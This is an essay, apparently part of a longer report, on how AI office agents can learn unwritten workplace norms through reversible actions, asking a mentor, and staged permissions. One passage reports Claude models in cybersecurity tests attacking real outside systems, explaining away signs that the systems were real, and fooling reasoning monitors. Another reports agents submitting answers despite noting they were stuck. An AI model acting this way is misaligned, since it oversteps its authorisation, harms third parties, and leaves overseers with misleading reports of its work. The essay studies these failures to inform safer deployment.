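The main objection is that someone must define harm in advance. To protect the office from a direct payment to Calder, the operator must penalize that payment or put it on the shield's list. But an operator who knew to do this could just tell the agent about Ruth.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that an agent needs outside knowledge to avoid every undesirable state. The travel agent got that knowledge from the manual, but the wholesaler's handbook doesn't mention Ruth. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes learning the constraints from demonstrations, which in an office would mean watching before acting.

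Limits are still useful despite this objection. An operator who has never seen the office can forbid payments above £500 or to new bank accounts, so that the agent loses little money through mistakes while it learns local customs. But the cap also stops the agent from learning how the office handles large invoices, and it doesn't limit the harm from breaking customs that don't involve money.

A better approach is to limit the agent to actions that somebody can undo. Amodei and colleagues described a version of this called "bounded exploration", in which the agent may act freely wherever people could recover from even its worst action, or where the harm would be small. The operator then needs to know only which actions are reversible, not which ones are against the rules. An outsider can often work this out by looking at how the payment systems and file histories work.

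### What counts as undoing

*POLAR* (2026) takes its definition of reversibility from classical planning, where an action is reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three practical requirements: there must be a full record of the earlier state; the agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

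Even a private file can be hard to restore. In one set of experiments, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit along with whatever a colleague had written since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the two had edited separate paragraphs, but it could not resolve overlapping edits.

Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by reversibility. They put 333 in the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. An agent that may use only reversible tools can therefore read a great deal but do little. These are draft ratings, and they may understate how hard the tools' effects are to undo. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with AI assistance, 67 were rated harder to undo than in the draft and only 6 easier.

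Some systems let an agent undo an action and still learn from it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task's effects become final only if the result meets set conditions. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents' memory and state, found a rollback method in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still had ways to undo outside effects such as payments.

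Norms are also hard to learn in a sandbox, because the agent learns them from other people's reactions, and people react only to what they notice. A sandbox copy of the accounts office has the invoices and the payment software, but Ruth isn't there to object, so the agent could pay Calder repeatedly without a complaint. The agent's actions have to be visible to the people who uphold the norm, but not yet to people with whom a mistake would be hard to repair.

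### Holding payments for a day

A delay can do this for payments. Suppose the agent starts paying invoices on its first morning, but the software holds each payment for a day, and any clerk can cancel it in that time. The agent queues the Calder invoice. Ruth sees it, cancels it and adds a note that Calder invoices come to her first. This takes some of her time and patience, but the office loses nothing else, and Calder and the bank know nothing about it. As in DAgger, the agent now has an example of a situation its own actions led to, with the right action supplied by someone who knows.

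Someone still has to read the queue. At 400 invoices a month, about 20 payments arrive each working day, and checking them at two minutes each takes a clerk 40 minutes. If the clerks skim, the agent can't tell whether a payment went out because it was right or because nobody looked. Suppose the agent is wrong about one invoice in fifty and the clerks catch four out of five of its mistakes. It then makes eight mistakes a month and may count the one or two that go through as correct. DAgger avoids this by having the expert label every situation, including those where the agent was right. A clerk could at least check a random sample of the payments carefully.

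The hold also keeps the agent out of the situation it most needs to practice. A cancelled payment never reaches Calder, so the agent never has to claim a refund. When a wrong payment gets through, the agent is no better prepared than one that had only watched. It could rehearse refunds in a simulation, but Amodei and colleagues expected some real-world learning always to be necessary, because simulators can't capture every complex situation. A sensible office would have a clerk take over the first few refunds and let the agent learn from how she handles them.

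For payments, acting within limits looks better than watching alone. The agent gets its answer about Calder on the first morning instead of after six weeks, and most of its mistakes take up only a few minutes of a clerk's time.

### Words

The same method doesn't work for what the agent tells people. Suppose a supplier asks why its prices are under review, and the agent replies that a competitor charges 8 per cent less. The office can delete the message from its own system, and perhaps from the supplier's, but the supplier still knows the figure. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class. Breaches of confidence inside a firm can't be undone either. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied posted a link to an unfinished poster, and removing the link would not have made anyone forget the draft.

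An insult can't be fully undone either. An apology may compensate for some of the damage, but the colleague will still remember the remark. Holding an agent's messages for a day would let a clerk stop the worst ones, but a chat message that arrives a day late is often useless. This is a serious gap because many unwritten norms are about communication, such as whom to copy in, what to mention in front of whom, and how bluntly to chase a late reply.

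The agent could instead start with remarks that are irreversible but trivial. An awkward message to one colleague who has agreed to correct the agent does hardly any harm, and her reaction may teach it a good deal. However, small harms can add up. One unnecessary tag in a bug report is minor, but the vice-president in those interviews got 16. The agent also has to judge beforehand which remarks are trivial, which depends partly on norms it hasn't learned yet. A joke about a late delivery is safe in most offices, but perhaps not in one that has just dismissed the driver.

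## The case for acting on the familiar and asking about the rest

An agent that can't tell whether a joke about a late delivery is safe could ask a colleague before making it. It could likewise pay the invoices it recognises and take the rest to a mentor. The main argument for this approach is that unfamiliarity depends on the situation, and unfamiliar situations can arise at any time, even after an observation period has ended.

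Suppose the accounts agent only watches through March and starts work on 1 April. Suppliers rarely ask to change their bank details, so the agent will probably meet its first such request around June, when it has full permission to act and nobody is watching. In March, it will have watched hundreds of invoices go by that any clerk would have paid. An agent that decides case by case could have paid those invoices in March and would still stop to ask about the bank details in June. It would also stop to ask if its own mistake meant it had to claim a refund from Calder. Nobody would have to guess how many weeks of watching are enough, because the agent would stay cautious for as long as it worked there and ask less often as it learned.

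### Preferring what the records support

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes what researchers call *pessimism* as preferring inaction to a risky action when the evidence is insufficient. Most algorithms that learn by trial and error are optimistic instead. They are designed on the assumption that later gains will make up for early mistakes. That is reasonable for choosing a headline, but it is reckless for choosing a bank account, where later gains may not make up for a mistake.

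The simplest form of pessimism needs only a fixed set of records. The agent averages the recorded results of each action, then subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of recorded cases n grows, for example 1/√n. Suppose clerks paid 9,000 invoices on the due date, with an average result of 1.0 on some scale, and two early for a discount, with an average of 1.3. Paying on the due date scores 1.0 − 0.01 = 0.99 and paying early scores 1.3 − 0.71 = 0.59, so the agent pays on the due date. An optimistic agent would add the same amounts instead of subtracting them, and would pay early.

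A policy that sticks to well-supported actions in this way is *conservative*. It gives some protection against distribution shift, because an action that hardly anyone has tried in a similar situation scores badly even if it looks good. But when the agent has to get a refund from Calder, no action has much support, so every score is low and the ranking means little. The agent then needs somebody to ask.

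### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that has someone to ask. The agent keeps a list of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and gives each a probability. It selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, say 95 per cent. For every possible plan, it finds the lowest expected reward among those models, and it prefers the plan for which this lowest reward is highest.

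Before each action, the agent also decides whether to hand over to the mentor. It randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's habits, with probabilities proportional to how much it believes them, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if that result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

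Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it hands over to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that if something has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to make it happen. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even know how to recognise it. The agent's hypotheses include a world that is identical to the real one until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. No experience before the event can count against that hypothesis, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers it. Any plan that leads to the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or hands over.

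If the agent's history began with two years of the clerks' payments, and no clerk had ever paid Calder without going to Ruth, the agent would probably not pay Calder on its own, even if it had never heard of the custom. But if a clerk had forgotten to go to Ruth even once, that protection would be gone. The agent would also be wary of harmless novelties, such as the first payment to a new supplier.

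The required pessimism can be extreme, too. Cohen and Hutter's upper limit on the chance of failure is the share of belief the agent ignores divided by the probability it first gave to the hypothesis in which the event ruins everything. If that probability was one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent means ignoring no more than a hundred-millionth of its belief. Nobody can do these calculations for a realistic office, and Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is practical only with very simple sets of models.

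### Surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced hypotheses about whole worlds with a test of similarity. A catastrophe, for them, is any harm that nobody can repair, so a leaked price could count as well as a car crash. In each of T rounds the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ₁ be the chance that the agent's choice avoids catastrophe in the first round, μ₂ the chance in the second if the first went well, and so on. The agent tries to maximise the product

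μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all the rounds.

Small risks add up quickly because the chances of surviving each round multiply. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds (0.999^1000). The accounts office processes 1,000 invoices in two and a half months. Over two years it processes 9,600, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is below one in ten thousand. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, the agent must keep the risk in each round to about one in 100,000.

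The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own. In most learning theory, only the average regret per round has to shrink, which permits a disaster as long as enough good rounds follow. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero, since an agent that asks every time would save the mentor little work.

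In general, if an algorithm's share of questions goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to one, which means that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe where the mentor would certainly have avoided one. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many sections. One of two actions is right in each section, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent with far fewer questions than sections therefore has to guess in most of them. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Under the steepest penalties the proof allows, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all the rounds is roughly one in 77,000.

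An office that has a separate arbitrary custom for every supplier and keeps adding new ones would be a case of this kind, because the agent would learn nothing about the next firm from an answer about Calder. The agent can get by with few questions only if the customs follow some pattern.

### The conditions for success

Plaut and colleagues then show that an algorithm can drive both the regret and the rate of asking to zero under four assumptions:

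- The mentor follows one fixed policy, which need not be the best one.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. Roughly, the right answers must rule out the wrong policies fast enough. (The paper measures this by the Littlestone dimension, or by the VC dimension if the situations arrive with some randomness.)
- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, then doing in x what the mentor would do in x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, where L is some constant. They call this *local generalization*.
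- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

The agent doesn't need to see how risky its actions were. Plaut and colleagues have it learn only from the mentor's answers, because people rarely learn how close they came to disaster.

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate according to the weights. Before taking the action that candidate recommends, it searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation differs from the current one by more than a set threshold, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.

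So an accounts agent can pay an invoice only if it has a similar one that the mentor paid. A similar invoice that the mentor sent to Ruth doesn't count in favour of paying. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity test limits the added risk from each mistake to at most L times the threshold.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 agent only has to avoid disaster, which it can do by paying no invoices. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires the agent to do its job well. The agent's actions now affect which situations it meets, nobody resets it after a mistake, and it may never see the same situation twice.

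Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and an agent that can't ask has to guess which is which. By the standard used in some earlier work, an agent in Hell would count as successful if it did as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who began in the same place and made their own choices, so an agent that ruins relations with Calder in its first week gets no credit for handling the quarrel well.

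The paper's central result is that any algorithm with the required guarantee against catastrophe also performs nearly as well as the mentor. Its average shortfall per round goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The method also works with a range of learning algorithms, while the earlier proof covered only one.

The agent may need an enormous number of rounds before its questions become rare, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total number of questions over T rounds grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), apart from some other factors. With ten numbers, halving the bound on the share of rounds with a question takes about four million times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of records could improve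 the bounds a good deal, because the agent would no longer have to cover every kind of situation with questions. This gives the agent a reason to read the archive before it starts asking.

### What a question is worth

Familiarity is only part of the decision, because a question about a £5 invoice can cost more than the mistake it prevents. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, A the cost of asking and W the cost of a wrong action. Acting costs (1 − p)W on average, so the agent should ask whenever

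p < 1 − A/W.

If a question takes up £1 of a clerk's time and a wrong payment costs £20 to sort out, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95 per cent sure. If acting on a false change of bank details would cost £50,000, the agent should be at least 99.998 per cent sure before it proceeds without asking. A newcomer should ask more often than these thresholds suggest, because they treat each case alone, and an answer about one Calder invoice also settles the next one.

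DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and comment moderation. They told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and estimated the accuracy at which each model switched from asking to acting. This threshold ranged from 53 per cent to over 90 per cent, and some models mostly asked even when their prediction was nearly certain to be right. A model's size didn't predict its threshold. Without the accuracy figures, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and condition.

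Training one small model to write out the cost calculation made its decisions almost perfect, including on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and only about 84 per cent of its decisions were right. So the arithmetic seems easy to teach, and the harder part is knowing the accuracy figure, p.

### Whether agents notice what they don't know

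Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for missing information in 300 software and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task, and an agent could recover them only by asking. Most of the gaps became apparent only as the agent worked. The models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when they had all the facts, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask. OpenAI's GPT models usually did not detect that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

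Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original paper, scored 38.3. Training can help, as Trinh and colleagues had already found with a smaller model. They rewarded it for each useful question and penalised it for each useless one. Practice on database tasks also improved its questions about software.

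Instructions can also help, but they help some agents more than others. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) reported on coding products that seldom asked questions, though most had built-in tools for doing so. Adding a question tool and firm instructions to ask raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7 to 53 per cent, but that of Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3 to 15 per cent. Claude Code improved most when the instructions stopped it from treating patterns in the existing code as an answer. Operators therefore can't assume that an instruction that works for one agent will work for another.

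Even the newer scores don't show that an agent would ask about Calder. The benchmark's tasks contain a missing fact, an ambiguity or a contradiction that an agent can find if it looks hard enough. A Calder invoice has no such flaw, because it matches its order to the penny. Scale Labs also found that models asked less well about software than about databases. Its explanation is that models know so much about ordinary software practice that they fall back on confident assumptions. They presumably know a lot about ordinary invoices too, so they may do the same with those.

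### Mentors who are busy, mistaken or out of date

A new agent has the most questions in its first weeks, when its colleagues have the least reason to be patient. If an office has 150 suppliers and the agent asks once about each, at two minutes a question, answering takes five hours of staff time in total. A clerk who checks every payment in a queue would spend more than thirteen hours a month. One office can manage five hours of questions, but people who are asked too many stop reading them carefully.

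Liaw and Plaut point out that a human supervisor for every AI system may be impractical, and they study an agent that has none. In each round the agent can act, where its possible gain is limited but its possible loss is not, or abstain and get nothing. They prove that an algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever it sees, can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent can't safely find out where acting would be beneficial, so it can only abstain. It learns nothing by abstaining, so an accounts agent without a mentor could leave the same kind of invoice unpaid for years. In practice it would also run up late fees, which aren't included in the model.

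A mentor can also be wrong. The theory guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, and some of the newer clerks have never heard of the Calder custom. If the agent asks one of them, the clerk will say "just pay it", and the agent will store that as a safe answer. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the agent at all. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a harmful sequence of actions that they would never have chosen themselves. Asking "What would you do with this?" is therefore safer than asking "Shall I pay this?", and it matches both lines of theory, in which the mentor supplies the action.

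The assumption of a fixed policy causes trouble when the policy changes. If Ruth retires and a colleague named Tom takes over the Calder invoices, the agent will still go to Ruth, because that is the answer it stored. The situation still looks familiar, so the similarity test never prompts a question. A random check might, but if the agent checks one invoice in fifty and Calder sends two a month, the first check on a Calder invoice will come after about two years on average. Stored answers need an expiry date, or someone has to tell the agent when people change jobs.

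### When the strange case looks familiar

The most serious objection is that a local norm can apply to a case that looks ordinary. If the agent compares invoices by amount, due date and whether they match an order, a Calder invoice will closely resemble thousands that clerks paid directly, so the agent will pay it without asking.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in their 2025 paper. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look alike, but they would differ in an important way if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm. They answer that a better description of the situation would put the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need that description if it can reliably detect unfamiliar cases. But a detector that puts Calder far from the other suppliers must already give weight to the supplier's name, and the importance of that name is much of what the newcomer has to learn. The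 proofs assume that the agent measures distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

If the agent treated every difference as important, it would ask about most of the invoices it saw. Sorting invoices by supplier gives 150 kinds, but adding three ranges of amount and five weekdays gives 2,250, which is more than the number of invoices the office receives in five months. A compromise is to count as familiar only what people in this office have done or confirmed, to sort by supplier first, and to look for small oddities in the records. For example, the payment log shows that Calder invoices take a day longer than others, and an agent that asked why would hear about Ruth before it paid anything.

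### Agents that misjudge where they are

An agent may also have good evidence that its situation is unusual and explain it away. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. The new assessment concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread signs that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

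In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model Claude Mythos 5 the outputs from its incident one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to read the outputs as evidence of a real system. The model could recognise the signs, but was worse at judging them when it was in the middle of a task and they gave it reason to stop. Another model realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the one in its exercise.

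In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The models had been instructed to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An accounts agent could still face a mild form of the same pressure when an invoice is due today and asking a question would make the payment late.

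It might therefore be safer for a separate system to judge what is familiar, provided that it doesn't simply read the agent's account of the situation. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. A checker given only the invoice and the office's records would avoid that influence, but it would still have to identify the supplier's name as relevant.

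## The case for granting permissions in stages

An agent that asks only when it notices something odd has to judge its own limits, and the Claude models in Anthropic's assessment sometimes judged theirs badly. Under staged permissions, the office instead decides what the agent may do without approval, based on how well the agent has done so far.

An office needs such a record more for an agent than for a clerk, because a clerk who can send £50,000 to a supplier has a job and a reputation to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents don't face penalties in the way people do, and argues that an agent should keep its authority only while current evidence justifies it.

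An agent's skill at one task is weak evidence of its skill at another, so the office should grant permissions skill by skill. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied was good at finding bugs but bad at judging whom to tag. Its team could have let it hunt for bugs alone while still requiring approval for its tags.

The office should also withdraw a permission faster than it grants one. If it promotes the accounts agent too late, clerks spend about thirteen hours a month checking payments that were fine, and a mistaken demotion only adds some extra checking. But if it demotes a failing agent too late, wrong payments go out as fast as the agent can make them.

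### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn these ideas into a procedure. The agent holds a separate rank for each skill, and there are four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Take in how people deal with each other and form hypotheses, but produce no outputs | Go over the agent's inferences with it in guided dialogue |
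| Sandbox | Write drafts that stay isolated from the office's systems | Review every draft |
| Draft | Put its work in line to go out | Approve each item before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Do the work alone, under continuous monitoring | Step in when something unusual happens |

The evidence for promotion comes mainly from the *correction rate*, the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct. For a window W of consecutive outputs, it is

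ρ(W) = (number corrected in W) / (number of outputs in W).

To move up from the sandbox or the draft tier, the agent must meet these conditions:

- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- Its correction rate is no higher than a set limit.
- If the office has a reliable automatic scorer, enough of the outputs in the latest window pass it.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records who did.

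Suppose that a window is 100 invoices, about a week's work, and that the limit on corrections is 5 per cent. Clerks correct 12 of the agent's payments in the first week, then 9, 7 and 4 in the next three weeks. In the fourth week the correction rate is below both the limit and the first week's rate, so the office manager may promote the agent. She doesn't have to, and the agent can't promote itself.

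Under a literal reading of the requirement to improve, an agent that needs no corrections in its first month can never leave the tier, because it can't get any better. An office would presumably make an exception for it.

It is harder to decide how finely to divide the skills. Calder sends two of every 400 invoices, so an agent that pays both without going to Ruth adds only half a percentage point to its correction rate and can still pass. If the office treats Calder invoices as a separate skill, the agent needs more than four years to fill one window of 100. Smaller windows would fill sooner, but two or three cases are too few to establish a rate of 5 per cent.

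The system moves a skill down a tier without anyone's consent when the correction rate rises above a second limit or when the agent's inputs seem too different from familiar ones. To regain the permission, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and obtain a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja use a rate so that a single mistake doesn't move the agent back and forth between tiers.

The system can also recalculate the rate after every invoice instead of waiting for a full window. Suppose the limit for demotion is 8 per cent and clerks have corrected 2 of the last 100 payments. A new invoice format then makes the agent get one payment in five wrong. At 20 invoices a day, the rate passes 8 per cent in two days, and the agent loses a permission that took at least four weeks to earn.

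Demotion is this fast only if somebody corrects the wrong payments. In the autonomous tier, clerks look only at exceptions, so the correction rate can fall just because people have stopped checking. If a clerk instead checks a random fifth of the payments and the system counts only those, demotion takes about nine working days. Weber and Taneja also include automatic scores and checks for unfamiliar inputs at this tier, but both would classify an invoice from Calder as familiar.

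### Leaving the observe-only tier

To move from observing to the sandbox, the agent needs only to sit through a set number of sessions, which Weber and Taneja don't specify, and get a person's consent. The conditions about corrections don't apply to this move, and the agent doesn't have to show that it has learned anything. In the accounts office, the agent could complete its sessions without seeing a single Calder invoice, and the manager could still approve the move.

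In this tier, the agent has no correction rate because it produces no outputs. People go over its inferences with it in guided dialogue, but promotion doesn't depend on the result. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that many accounts of how a professional thinks will fit any finite set of observations, so the agent may leave with the wrong one. The lack of a test does little damage as long as people review every draft in the next tier, but it makes the length of the observation period a guess, while the rest of the scheme relies on evidence. An office could turn the dialogue into a test by asking the agent to list the customs it has inferred and having several colleagues mark the list. If Ruth isn't on it, the agent should watch for longer or someone should tell it about her.

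In the later tiers, staff learn about the agent, and the agent learns about the office from their corrections. Each correction leaves a pair of outputs, the one the person rejected and the one they preferred. The system retrieves these pairs when a similar case comes up, which can change the agent's work within hours. These changes are easy to reverse because the model stays the same. Once enough pairs have accumulated, the developer may retrain the model on them and can reject the new version if tests show a drop in quality.

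### A small pilot

Weber and Taneja tested parts of their system on an open collection of material about one professional's methods. In each arm, one language model answered 40 to 60 prompts, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as fit with the expert's method and whether the advice gave a clear next step. With plain retrieval from the collection, the average score was 0.717. Two methods that generated several answers and chose among or combined them raised it to 0.780 and 0.803. When the system also had structured guides to the professional's method and style, the average reached 0.957.

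In the other arm, the prompts moved to a new topic, and the average score fell to 0.930. The score for a clear next step fell to 0.770. Generating answers a different way brought the average back to 0.957.

The pilot can't show that staged permissions work, because neither arm promoted or demoted an agent. A model produced the scores before any human had checked the answers, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. They describe the pilot as an illustration of the mechanisms. The scoring may also favour the guides, because it rewards answers that match the expert's method and style, which the guides describe. For now, the case for the Digital Apprentice therefore rests on its reasoning.

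### Levels of autonomy

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs all the work. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver of important steps, and finally an observer who can only watch the logs and switch the agent off.

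Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capabilities. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues suggest instead that higher levels of autonomy come as general capabilities progress. Feng and colleagues have the better argument for an agent in an unfamiliar office, because a new model may be far better at accounting than the old one and still know no more about Ruth.

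Weber and Taneja complain that such scales describe the levels without a procedure for moving between them. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate, issued by an outside body, that would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would apply to particular technical specifications and a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. On that principle, an agent that had earned permission to pay invoices in one office would have to earn it again in the next. This would be expensive for an operator with fifty offices, but each office may have someone like Ruth.

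Feng and colleagues would find an agent's autonomy level by first running it on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement step by step until it succeeds. This order suits a benchmark because failure there does no harm. In a live office, the agent would have to start with close human involvement, which would then be reduced step by step.

### Official guidance and the employee analogy

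Singapore's government advises organisations to deploy AI agents gradually. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from its Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. In one of the framework's case studies, GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tools. It is now extending them to other agencies, with contractors to follow, and is gradually adding approved connections.

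In another case study, Dayos, which sells automation software, grants its IT help desk agent autonomy according to risk. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests on its own. These make up 60 per cent of the total, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

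An office could combine the two approaches by using risk to set the highest tier a skill may ever reach, and the agent's record to decide when the skill gets there. The accounts agent might then earn the right to pay ordinary invoices alone, while changes to a supplier's bank details would always need a clerk's approval.

Business writers also recommend a staged approach, comparing agents with staff. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises companies to treat agents more like employees than like new technology, introducing them gradually and giving them defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. Scott, in *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake*, written for the software company Workday, suggests starting the agent in shadow mode, followed by a 30-day probation in which a person approves every action at first and moves to spot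 checks as the agent proves reliable.

A clerk who passes probation remains the same person, but a vendor may replace an agent's model overnight. The new model may handle the same invoices differently, so the old record is no longer good evidence about it. IMDA advises that a change to the model or to the agent's autonomy may call for a full review. The office could return an updated agent to the draft tier for a few weeks and keep its store of corrections.

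### Stages in office products

Several companies now sell office agents with stages of this kind. Microsoft's Case Management Agent, which handles customer-service cases, has an unusually full set, with each line of business set by an administrator to disabled, shadow mode, confirmation by a member of staff, or full automation. According to Microsoft's *Use shadow mode for Case Management Agent predictions* (2026), administrators can use shadow mode on live cases to judge whether the agent is ready for automation. As Microsoft describes the settings, the administrator just selects one, so a line of business can go from disabled to full automation without any time in shadow mode.

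Draft stages are more common. With the customer-service software Trengo, a new user can have 30 days in which the AI prepares every reply and nothing goes out until a person approves it. HappyFox, which makes help-desk software, starts new agents in a supervised mode by default. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* leaves the choice between supervised and autonomous work to the administrator of each workspace. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes approval that a company can require for individual tools, which comes closest to promotion skill by skill. (Coding agents such as Claude Code have permission modes too.)

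In bill payment, the business used in the example, Ramp switches on its AI features for customers automatically. This grants less autonomy than it may seem to, because features such as fraud detection flag bills for attention, and the tool for suppliers' emails drafts replies.

The customer usually decides whether to promote the agent, typically through an administrator. This is better than leaving the decision to an outside operator, who has less to lose from a mistake. But the administrator of a payment system may never have heard of the Calder custom. Before anyone promotes the agent, the office should ask the people who would have to deal with its mistakes, including Ruth in this case.

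These stages are also mainly tests of the agent. Microsoft's shadow mode, for example, gives administrators a list of predictions to review, and someone still has to tell the agent about any custom it missed.

### Driverless cars in new cities

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now has a routine for entering new cities. According to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its cars' driving in the new city with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities. It adjusts the software where necessary and validates it on real roads and in simulation. The cars then drive without a human specialist, and later they carry members of the public. Waymo was about to begin driverless operation in Dallas when it published this in November 2025, and it opened the service there to anyone in August 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

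Employees are often the first passengers in driverless cars. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced rides for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In San Francisco, Waymo (2022) carried a group of "trusted testers" for six months before it offered driverless rides to its staff. An office can likewise choose who is exposed to a new agent's mistakes. An accounts agent could start by writing only to a few colleagues who have agreed to correct it, and write to suppliers later.

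Waymo also goes back a step when it changes the car. It already operated in more than ten cities when it started driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5, but it put a specialist in the vehicle. Waymo uses this step to validate its technology on a new type of vehicle before removing the specialist (Quartz, 2026). This is a precedent for sending an agent back to the draft tier when its model changes.

Waymo also seeks out rare conditions in advance. Before taking its newest driving system to Denver, it made training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York to prepare the software for winter. An office can find rare cases in its archive and test an agent on them. Microsoft lets administrators run simulations on up to 100 past cases, which they can filter. With a similar tool, the wholesaler could test its agent on two years of Calder invoices in an afternoon, although somebody would have to know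 to pick those invoices.

Offices are harder to learn than cities in one respect, because their silly rules are often unwritten and hard to predict, while most traffic rules are public. Waymo reports finding fewer local peculiarities with each new city, but an agent may find as many in its fiftieth office as in its fifth.

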